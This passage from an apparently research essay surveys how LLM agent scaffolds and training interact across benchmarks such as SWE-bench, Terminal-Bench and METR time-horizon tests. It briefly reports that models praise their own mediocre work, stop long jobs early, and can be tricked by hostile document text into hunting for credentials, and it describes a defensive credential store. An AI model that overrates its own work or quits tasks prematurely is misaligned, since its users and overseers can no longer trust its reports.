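| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Training on 293 tasks in Codex mostly taught the model to use Codex's unfamiliar tools and way of submitting changes. It can hardly have taught the model to fix bugs from scratch, since the model could already fix about a third of them when working in the other three scaffolds. In Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's own developer, the gain was 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500, which is well within chance.

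The difference between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 30.8 points to 14. The "after" column covers four different models, so this doesn't mean that one model's spread fell by half. The experiment doesn't show how the copy trained in Codex would do in Pi.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the tools change after training. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. The three training scaffolds offered the same 13 tools but different amounts of information. The sparsest gave each tool a one-line description. The middle one also listed the tools the model could validly use at each step. The richest added full descriptions of when and how each tool works, and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

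After training, the researchers merged the 13 tools into 5 with new names. To go to a drawer, the model had previously called a tool named Go, but now it had to call ReceptacleControl with "navigate_to" as one of the arguments. The prompt described the new tools, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the sparsest scaffold succeeded on only 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any training.

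A GRPO variant that assigns credit step by step greatly improved scores with the original tools, but the sparsely trained model still lost 47.8 points when the tools changed. It made up plausible tool names, and 81.2% of its calls were invalid. The model trained in the richest scaffold fell only 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6%, and 95.7% of its calls had the right format.

Providing the richer information only at test time recovered little. With GRPO, models trained in the sparsest scaffold and then moved to the other two scored 20.7 and 22.5 points below models trained in those scaffolds from the start. Brief extra training in the new scaffold helped a smaller model but did not close the gap.

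These results are compatible with the idea that a model absorbs more strategy when trained under a minimal scaffold. All three of Kim and colleagues' scaffolds are minimal in the sense used here, since none prescribes a strategy. They differed in the information they gave the model, and part of that information, the list of valid tools, came straight from the game's simulator. Few real tasks could provide such a list. A likely explanation for the difference in results is that a model trained with full tool descriptions is rewarded for reading them, whereas one trained with one-line descriptions can simply memorise the calls. The result for the middle scaffold fits this explanation, since it kept the short descriptions and its model lost 45.2 points. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in an online shopping simulation, but they limit their conclusions to small and medium open models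 on narrow tasks.

### One training scaffold or many

The obvious remedy is to vary the scaffold during training, and *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a control. The researchers divided a scaffold into five parts (system prompt, tools, the format of returned results, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, which gave 243 combinations. One version of the tools replaced their names with meaningless identifiers and added decoys that did nothing. The researchers picked 18 combinations so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice. They then trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 18 combinations and another on the base scaffold alone, with the same budget. These are the success rates on a benchmark of general office and file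 tasks.

| Scaffold used in the test | Trained on the base scaffold | Trained on 18 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Base scaffold | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 combinations new to both | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The model trained on one scaffold lost 11.7 points when the scaffold's parts changed. Varied training cut that loss to 1 point, with almost no drop on the base scaffold. In Claude Code, which neither trained model had seen, varied training only cut the loss from 13.8 points to 10. So it helped more with new mixtures of familiar parts than with a product built by someone else. Both trained models still did better in Claude Code than the untrained model, which scored 37.6%. But in two of six comparisons across benchmarks and model sizes, the model trained with GRPO on one scaffold did slightly worse in Claude Code than the untrained one.

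In tests on a smaller model, training on the chosen 18 scaffold combinations worked better than training on a random 18 or on all 243, even though the 243 included the test combinations. With a fixed budget, spreading the training over all 243 leaves little practice in each.

In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained on existing scaffolds instead of constructed ones. Training on one scaffold, ZeroClaw, raised a Qwen model's scores in OpenClaw and Codex by 3.3 and 4.6 points. Training on all three raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, and raised the ZeroClaw score more than training on ZeroClaw alone. However, the gap between the best and worst scaffold grew from 21.1 points to 27.6, because ZeroClaw gained more than OpenClaw. The odds ratio between them fell slightly, from 3.7 to 3.6. Training on several scaffolds can therefore raise every score without bringing the scores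 much closer together.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's model, explains why developers may prefer small purpose-built scaffolds to finished products for this kind of training. Finished products add safeguards, fixed workflows and long lists of constraints to the loop, and their parts depend on one another, so a developer cannot change one part alone. Xiaomi's team therefore trains on many "mini-harnesses", configured differently for coding, general, visual and security tasks.

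### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight configurations

DeepSeek-AI used reinforcement learning to train a far larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in OpenCode, Pi, several versions of Claude Code, and three modes of DeepSeek Harness. The team then merged the weights from runs in different scaffolds and continued training from the merged model. It tested the finished model in eight configurations, with the same settings and tasks in each, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark.

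| Scaffold | Named as a training scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

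DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model's abilities transfer well and do not depend on the conventions of one scaffold. The model certainly did not collapse in the way that Kim and colleagues saw, or as Qwen3.5-4B did in Codex before training. But its scores still vary across scaffolds by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench difference looks small because scores there are high, but the model fails about 16% of tasks in Codex and about 9% in the Minimal mode. On DeepSWE, its score ranges from just above Claude Opus 5's reported 74.0% to below Kimi K3's 67.5%, depending on the scaffold.

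Familiarity with the scaffolds does not explain their ranking. On DeepSWE, the model does best in mini-SWE-agent and nearly worst in Codex, and DeepSeek-AI names neither as a training scaffold. The two plainest configurations lead on both benchmarks, as one would expect if the model had learned in training the strategy that the others prescribe. But Pi is also small and ranks near the bottom on DeepSWE. The table also doesn't include a version of the model trained in only one scaffold, so it can't show how much of the robustness came from training in several. Bai and colleagues make that comparison, but only for much smaller models.

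### Which choices narrow the spread

Training should narrow the scaffold spread when it varies the scaffold's parts independently, changes tool names and formats while keeping the tools' functions the same, and uses prompts that describe the tools fully enough for the model to benefit from reading the descriptions. Fine-tuning on runs from several scaffolds should also help. The spread is unlikely to reach zero, because some of it comes from defects in the scaffolds, such as a shell command that can hang forever with no signal to the model.

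Reinforcement learning in a single scaffold should widen the spread between scaffolds, most of all when that scaffold has unusual tools or a fixed sequence of stages. Training on features that few other scaffolds offer, such as Agent Team mode, should also widen it. A developer who sells a model together with a scaffold may accept this. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose developer fine-tunes on runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, but runs reinforcement learning in the scaffold its customers use, so that the model trains with the tools it will have in the product. Training in the product's scaffold does not guarantee that a model will score highest there, since Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score in Li and colleagues' tests.

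The same training run can therefore shrink the scaffolding gain and widen the spread in performance across scaffolds. A model trained at length in one plain scaffold may learn to plan, test and recover without help, so an elaborate scaffold adds less. It may also come to depend on that scaffold's particular tools and do much worse in a product with different ones. Training in varied scaffolds can keep the benefit with less of this dependence, though it lowered the score of Bai and colleagues' larger model on the base scaffold by 0.2 points.

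## The argument that hand-built scaffolds lose their advantage

If training can take over a scaffold's functions, the work that engineers put into elaborate scaffolds may not last. Several researchers and developers argue that it won't. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An elaborate scaffold mostly makes up for things the model does badly.
2. Training removes those weaknesses faster than scaffold builders find new ones to work on.
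3. A strategy imposed on a model that no longer needs it costs tokens and can lower the score.
4. So the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a minimal one shrinks with each generation of models, and may turn negative.

Each strategy part of a scaffold helps the model solve some tasks it would otherwise fail, but makes it fail some it would otherwise solve, for example by using up the budget or steering it away from a good approach. The figures below are invented, in percentage points, and assume that the parts don't affect one another.

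| Part | Rescued, older model | Rescued, newer model | Spoiled, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning stage | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Context resets | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate reviewer | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 6 |

The full scaffold raises the older model's score by 18 points and lowers the newer model's by 1. Without the planning stage and the resets, it raises the newer model's score by 1 point. So builders can avoid lowering a newer model's score by removing parts of the scaffold that no longer help, but this alone can't restore the 18-point gain. To do that, they would have to find new weaknesses in the model for the scaffold to address.

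### Brown, Sutton and how much they claim

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's first reasoning model, o1, called scaffolds a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness." He made the argument in June 2025 in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast. His main evidence was that before reasoning models, engineers built systems that made many calls to models such as GPT-4o to get something like reasoning out of them. Reasoning models then did the same from a single question, and Brown said that the older machinery in many ways made the results worse. He expected the scaffolds that people were building on top of reasoning models to become unnecessary too.

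His forecast had no date beyond "eventually". He agreed that scaffolds were useful at the time and that a company whose product gained from one should build it, but he advised against spending six months on something that might be worthless six months later. He also accepted some software around the model. When the hosts asked about chess, he said a developer should give the model a tool for checking whether a move is legal. He objected to letting the model make an illegal move and then take it back, because a robot that breaks something can't undo the action. The checking tool counts as access, so "no harness" in Brown's sense still allows tools.

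Brown also told Latent Space that he had opposed testing OpenAI's models on Pokémon with a scaffold built for the game. OpenAI's o3 did not get far without one, and he thought the right response was to improve the model in general. His view is partly about what a benchmark should measure, so someone could agree with it and still expect scaffolds to remain useful in products.

The argument comes from Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which predates language-model agents. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where built-in knowledge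 helped at first, but progress then leveled off and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

Sutton's essay does not mention scaffolds for language models, and the analogy is only partly sound. A fixed sequence of stages resembles built-in human knowledge, and training is a form of learning. But Sutton favours search as well as learning, and some elaborate scaffolds are largely search, since they run many attempts and pick the best. Such a scaffold can improve as computation gets cheaper, so the essay gives no reason to expect it to lose to a simple loop. Sutton's examples also play out over decades, while a company choosing a scaffold may care about the next six months.

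Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that engineers can either work now to extend a model's capability by "maybe 10-20%" in some domain or wait for the next model, according to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on a podcast interview. The notes add that his team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Cherny's figure is a rough guess, but it implies that scaffolding helps in the meantime.

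### What the parts are for

Anthropic's engineers have explained in detail why they added and removed scaffold parts. In March 2026, one of them described a scaffold for building complete applications without human help. A planner agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator agent wrote the application in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator agent clicked through the running application as a user would, and failed a sprint if it scored below the threshold for any criterion.

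Each part addressed a weakness the engineer had observed. Without the planner, the generator started building at once and produced a less ambitious application. The sprints kept the model coherent over a long build. The scaffold included an evaluator because models grading their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. An older version also had context resets, in which a fresh agent took over with notes from the previous one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed these because it rushed to finish as it neared what it took to be its context limit, a behavior the engineer called "context anxiety".

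The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker twice, once with the full scaffold and once as a single agent. The run with the scaffold cost over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, the game did not respond to input. In the scaffold's version, the character moved, although one level the application generated had a wall too high to jump. This is a single pair of runs judged by the person who built the scaffold, but the difference was large.

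Some parts of a scaffold, however, exist for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox where the model's code runs, so the code cannot reach them even if hostile text in a document tricks the model into looking for them. Anthropic's engineers considered issuing credentials with narrow powers instead, but that would have assumed the model couldn't do much harm with them, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve. The service also keeps its record of each session outside the scaffold, so that when the scaffold crashes, a new copy can resume from the last event.

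Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that when a model acts through bash, the scaffold receives every action in the same form, as a string of text. A dedicated tool instead gives the scaffold named arguments that it can check, log or show to the user for approval, which matters most for actions that are hard to reverse.

None of this refutes the argument about elaborate scaffolds, because a minimal scaffold can also have a safe credential store. But it does mean that the first premise holds for the strategy parts of a scaffold and not for scaffolds as a whole. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found the same division on machine-learning tasks. Letting the model edit files and run code had by far the largest effect, while additional search, delegation and parallel agents brought no significant gain.

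*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates scaffold parts that compensate for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from parts that manage context or keep roles separate. It argues that the second kind does not obviously depend on how strong the model is. A task longer than the context window will always need some software to handle the overflow. But Anthropic's experience suggests that this distinction is not enough to predict which parts will last. Anthropic dropped context resets, which manage context, because a newer model behaved differently, and kept automatic summarising, which does a similar job more simply.

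### Old weaknesses and new ones

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and the Anthropic engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator from the end of every sprint to the end of the build. The new scaffold produced a browser-based music production program. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints, and the whole run took about four hours and cost about $124 in tokens.

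These accounts support the premise that training removes weaknesses, but they are not controlled tests. The engineer changed the model, the scaffold and the request together, and reports no run of Opus 4.6 with the sprints. The result shows that Opus 4.6 can manage without sprints on one project, but not how much sprints would still have added. The engineer had earlier tried cutting the scaffold back drastically, which failed to match the original, and after that removed one part at a time.

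The argument also depends on weaknesses disappearing faster than new ones appear, and none of these accounts measures either rate. New weaknesses can appear when models take on harder tasks. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks Opus 4.6 could reliably handle alone, but it still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. In the music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button toggled without recording anything. The engineer concluded that the range of interesting scaffolds changes as models improve but does not shrink.

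Training data also lags behind current practice. The generator struggled to build working AI agents into the applications because Claude's training data barely covered such a recent technique. The engineer therefore added instructions for it while removing the sprints. A later model may learn this technique in training, but by then developers will probably want to use another that is too new to be well covered in its training data.

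Models showed further weaknesses on longer tasks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic justified a new feature for running teams of agents partly by citing "agentic laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a long job, and "self-preferential bias", the old problem of models favouring their own work. Cherny describes a similar shift in whole companies. He told Fortune (2026) that writing code was Anthropic's first bottleneck, and that once Claude Code had removed it, reviewing code became the next. Anthropic responded with a team of Claude reviewers with different personas, which he said was thorough but used a lot of tokens. Maintainability and security came next, and Anthropic built automated routines for those too.

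Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which tasks people have in mind. On a fixed set of tasks, the gain from scaffolding should fall as models learn to do them unaided. On the hardest work that people currently give to agents, the gain could stay the same for years, because people assign harder work as models improve. A comparison that holds the tasks constant won't detect any gain that now appears on harder tasks instead.

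A better model can also get more out of the same part of a scaffold. Anthropic tested three models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts chosen to be hard to find on the web, using a scaffold that summarised the history when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large a budget it had for summarising, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% in the same setup. Summarising helped Sonnet 4.5 little, apparently because the model chose badly what to keep.

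The same is true of memory files. When Claude played Pokémon with a folder for notes, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like creatures, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had 10 well-organised files, including a list of lessons from its mistakes, and had won three gym badges. Both models had the folder, but only the newer one used it well. Similarly, Brown told Latent Space that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, because a model needs some ability before it can benefit. A scaffold part may therefore become more useful for a while as models improve, before training makes it redundant.

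### The cost of strategy that a model no longer needs

Claude Code offers evidence that developers' instructions become outdated as models improve. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, reports that his team removed over 80% of its system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This rule was sometimes wrong, but it was worth having because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt asks Claude to match the style of the surrounding code.

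Performance didn't drop on those evaluations, which shows that the deleted text no longer helped there but not that it did harm, the stronger claim in the third premise. Anthropic's evidence of harm consists of observations without published scores. Shihipar's team read transcripts in which the system prompt, the user and other instruction files gave Claude contradictory instructions about comments, and Claude had to think harder to reconcile them. The team also found that examples of how to use a tool now limit what the newest models try.

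Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, interviewed Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Shihipar said that removing examples had been "extremely helpful" because the models were more creative than the examples. Wu described an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which made little sense when the user only wanted a line of text changed. She also said the team is not fully confident in its tests of prompt changes. Only the most advanced models get the short prompt, and older ones keep the full version. This fits the argument well, since the team judged the same instructions worth keeping for older models but not for the most advanced ones.

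The financial cost of a scaffold part depends on its type. Instructions at the start of a prompt can be cached, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, so unneeded instructions are fairly cheap, although they still take up room in the context window. Extra agents cost much more. The game maker's scaffold, for example, raised the cost twentyfold.

But Claude Code has also grown. According to the Anthropic post that reports the 80% cut, the product now has many more tools, as well as automatic memory and skills, which are instruction files that the model opens when it needs them. The team's instructions on verification and code review are now in skills, so some of the 80% was moved rather than deleted.

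At about the same time, Anthropic added a more elaborate structure called "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes its own scaffold for the task at hand (*A harness for every task*, June 2026). According to InfoQ, the scaffold is a JavaScript program that assigns work to several agents, checks their results and determines how long the job runs. In a typical bug-finding workflow, Claude searches a codebase in parallel and then has every finding verified independently (Anthropic, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*). Anthropic's engineers had previously built such scaffolds by hand for research, security analysis and code review, because the standard Claude Code did not reach peak performance on those tasks.

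Dynamic workflows only partly support the argument. The model now writes the strategy that engineers used to write by hand, so hand-built scaffolds have lost some of their advantage. But the resulting system has more agents and more checks than a simple loop, so scaffolding has not become minimal. OpenAI's own Codex has also moved away from Brown's ideal by adding support for subagents.

### A better scaffold on BrowseComp

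Anthropic also uses BrowseComp to illustrate its advice to let the model do more and the scaffold less. Giving Opus 4.6 the ability to filter its own tool outputs raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Web searches had been putting whole pages into the context window, relevant or not, and the change let Claude write code to keep only the useful parts. The result first appeared in Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), which compares two models with and without filtering and with no other tools.

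| Benchmark and model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepsearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepsearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

This change improved the scaffold more than it shrank it. Anthropic removed the fixed rule that every search result goes to the model in full, and added a tool for running code during searches. The model could then decide what to keep, but only because engineers had changed the software around it. Both conditions used the same weights, so training can't explain the 16.3-point difference.

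Opus 4.6, the more capable model, also gained more. On BrowseComp, filtering removed 30% of Opus 4.6's failures and 20% of Sonnet 4.6's, and multiplied their odds of success by 1.94 and 1.75, respectively. Two models from one generation can't establish a trend, and Anthropic reports no repeated runs. Still, if all scaffold improvements faded as models got stronger, one would expect Opus 4.6 to gain less. Across both benchmarks, filtering cut input tokens by 24% on average, but the total price of Opus 4.6's tokens rose, probably because writing the filters takes output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

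The experiment would have tested the argument more directly if it had included a filter written by engineers. Anthropic mentions such a filter and says that Claude is better placed than the scaffold to decide what to keep, but reports no score for one. If Claude's own filters beat a hand-written one with Opus 4.6 but lost to it with an older model, that would show absorption. The reported result shows how much a model's score can depend on access to one more tool.

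### The weaker claim that survives

A narrower version of the argument holds up against these objections. A hand-built part that prescribes strategy to make up for a particular weakness in the model loses its value on the same tasks once training has removed that weakness. It then uses tokens without helping and may get in the way, so builders have to retest each part whenever a new model arrives. The context resets, the sprints and most of Claude Code's system prompt are plausible examples, although Anthropic mentions a systematic evaluation only for the system prompt.

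The narrower claim applies mainly to the strongest models. Claude Code still gives its older models the long prompt. In Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison, a specialised scaffold still seemed to help the smallest model, though the difference was within the margin of error. A company that runs a small, cheap model may keep benefiting from an elaborate scaffold, at least until it changes models.

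For Brown's forecast that scaffolds will wash away to come true, models would also have to learn long tasks as quickly as people assign longer ones, and developers would have to stop finding useful structures to add. Anthropic and OpenAI were both still adding them in mid-2026. A year of contrary evidence doesn't refute the forecast, because Brown said "eventually", but the lack of a date makes it hard to test.

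The narrower claim is easier to test. If it is true, an elaborate scaffold built for an older model should help a newer one less on the same tasks, and most of the drop in benefit should come from the parts that prescribe strategy. Removing tools should hurt both models.

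## Measurements in which the scaffold matters less

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold often find small differences in score. Nearly all of them compare finished scaffolds on models from a single period, so few show whether the choice of scaffold used to matter more.

### METR's test of native scaffolds

In February 2026, METR checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds understate what models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI optimise Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so readers of METR's results had wondered whether those products would give longer time horizons. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

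METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on many random samples drawn with replacement from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though Triframe's lead was not statistically significant.

The first comparison comes close to measuring a scaffolding gain, since ReAct is a minimal scaffold, and it showed no gain. The second compared METR's elaborate scaffold, Triframe, with Codex, a simple loop. If Triframe's lead is real, GPT-5 gained something from an elaborate scaffold, although METR had not tuned it to OpenAI's models in particular. Preliminary runs with the scaffolds swapped also suggest a gain for GPT-5, which did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

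Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. To see whether this was enough, METR plotted the score each system would have had at smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that system with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

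METR also read transcripts of tasks on which a native scaffold did much worse than METR's own. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It still considers its adaptations of the two products rough, and thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agents not to give up early, could make them moderately better. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a variant that may use Codex better, but doubts that switching to it would more than double the horizon.

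Claude Code and Codex may also have performed worse because they had no human user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by reporting to a nonexistent user, for example offering to commit its changes. People mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's agents work alone.

METR concludes that the difference for these two models isn't huge. It could still be moderate in either direction. Both models are now old, and METR wrote that it expected to repeat the measurement as new models came out.

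### SWE-bench Verified from GPT-4o to Claude 4

In 2024, the choice of scaffold made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.2% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, which left less to the model by taking it through a fixed pipeline instead of an autonomous loop.

Later Claude results on the benchmark are often within a few points of each other, but the survey's figures for them aren't evidence that the gap closed, because they mix scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The matched leaderboard entries in Hu and colleagues are better evidence, since each compares two scaffolds on one model. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and OpenHands' lead fell similarly. The scaffold listed as "Tools" also has an entry for the stronger Claude 4 Opus, with which it led mini-SWE-agent by 5.6 points.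 As a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures, the "Tools" lead was nearly the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with Claude 4 Sonnet, where it was 21%, and it was still 17% with Claude 4 Opus.

These scores come from leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, so teams can use different budgets, and the newer model may know more of the answers. Web access is another problem. When *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified with the network open, 71% of the attempts fetched the original fix from GitHub. A model that can download the fix has little need for a good scaffold, so the scores may understate the gap between scaffolds.

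### Changing the scaffold and running it again

*What Does a Harness Buy?* discarded those runs and repeated the experiment with network access limited to the model. It ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran many of the same systems unchanged, which shows how much scores vary by chance. The results below are for four of the models on 445 of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks. Where there are two figures, the second is from the rerun.

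| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is one of the most precise measurements of a scaffolding gain. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Comparisons of two scaffolds on a single model are less precise, and the interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve.

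The DeepSeek row shows why the reruns matter. In the first run, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. A study with only the second run would have reported a significant scaffold effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

All seven models also attempted the 45 hardest tasks. Two identical runs gave different outcomes on a median of 13% of these tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed the outcome on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. Equal rates don't prove that the scaffold had no effect. A scaffold that turned 9% of tasks from failure to success and 4% from success to failure would also change 13% of outcomes, but it would raise the success rate by 5 points. The researchers therefore used the two Qwen models to check whether the same scaffold kept solving the same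 tasks. When only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs, it was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7.

Two of the gaps they measured are large. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points in the table above, probably in part because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. 34 of its attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. Real effects in opposite directions can therefore average out to near zero.

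With only 45 tasks, the test would miss a 13-point difference about half the time. Even on the 445 tasks, one run per scaffold can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The study ran only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on its two benchmarks outside software repair. On one of them, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals ruled out any gap above 2 points between scaffolds.

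### Three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues reported a comparison with more and harder tasks. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with 50 minutes per task and no web access. In this table, the number in brackets is how many of the 51 hardest tasks the system solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
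|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 7.5 |

Only one of the six differences between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is statistically significant, the 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3. The task accounts for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%.

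The 0.29% understates how much the scaffold matters. It is a share of the variance in single pass-or-fail outcomes, and most of that variance comes from the task and from chance. If two scaffolds differed by 6 points for every model, with an average score of 94% as here, the scaffold would still account for only about 1.6% of the variance. The model's share is small for the same reason, although it clearly matters whether a company uses Kimi K3 or Inkling. Each system attempted each task only once, so the remaining 65% also includes both chance and any tendency of a scaffold to suit particular tasks, and the data can't separate the two.

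The scores are also close to the maximum, which leaves GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 little room to differ. Kimi K3 failed about 26 tasks in Pi and about 15 in OpenCode, so switching from Pi to OpenCode removed over two fifths of its failures. Part of that difference came from a defect in which Pi and OpenCode put a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, on the agent's path than the grader used. In 13 attempts across the study, the agent rebuilt a component with that version and the grader then crashed. Kimi K3 made five of those attempts in Pi and two in OpenCode.

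Inkling, which had more room to differ, solved 21 of the 51 hard tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points. But it solved 48 more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi overall, and 37 of those were outside the hard set, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. GLM-5.3's results on the hard tasks were almost identical in all three scaffolds.

### Weaker models and their scaffolds

Inkling was the weakest of those three models and the most sensitive to its scaffold. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with ten models in *Harness-Bench*. They built 274 general office, data and software tasks and ran each model once on every task in each of seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit for each completed part. Average scores ranged from about 26 to 73 out of 100, so a ceiling could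 not have hidden the differences.

The best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode. Much of the spread among the stronger models comes from one small scaffold, Nanobot. Without it, the three GPT-5.6 models each vary by at most 3.3 points, while Gemma-4-31B still varies by 6.9 and Kimi K3 by 9.5.

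Yao and colleagues find a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and the standard deviation of its scores across scaffolds. A value of −1 would mean that a higher average always came with less variation. The correlation is −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B.

Some of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined, because a single very poor result both lowers a model's average and raises its variation. Qwen3.8-27B averages about 62 in the five scaffolds that suit it, higher than Gemma-4-31B scores in any scaffold, but its poor results in Goose and Nanobot pull its overall average to the bottom. A fairer test would rank models by an independent measure of ability.

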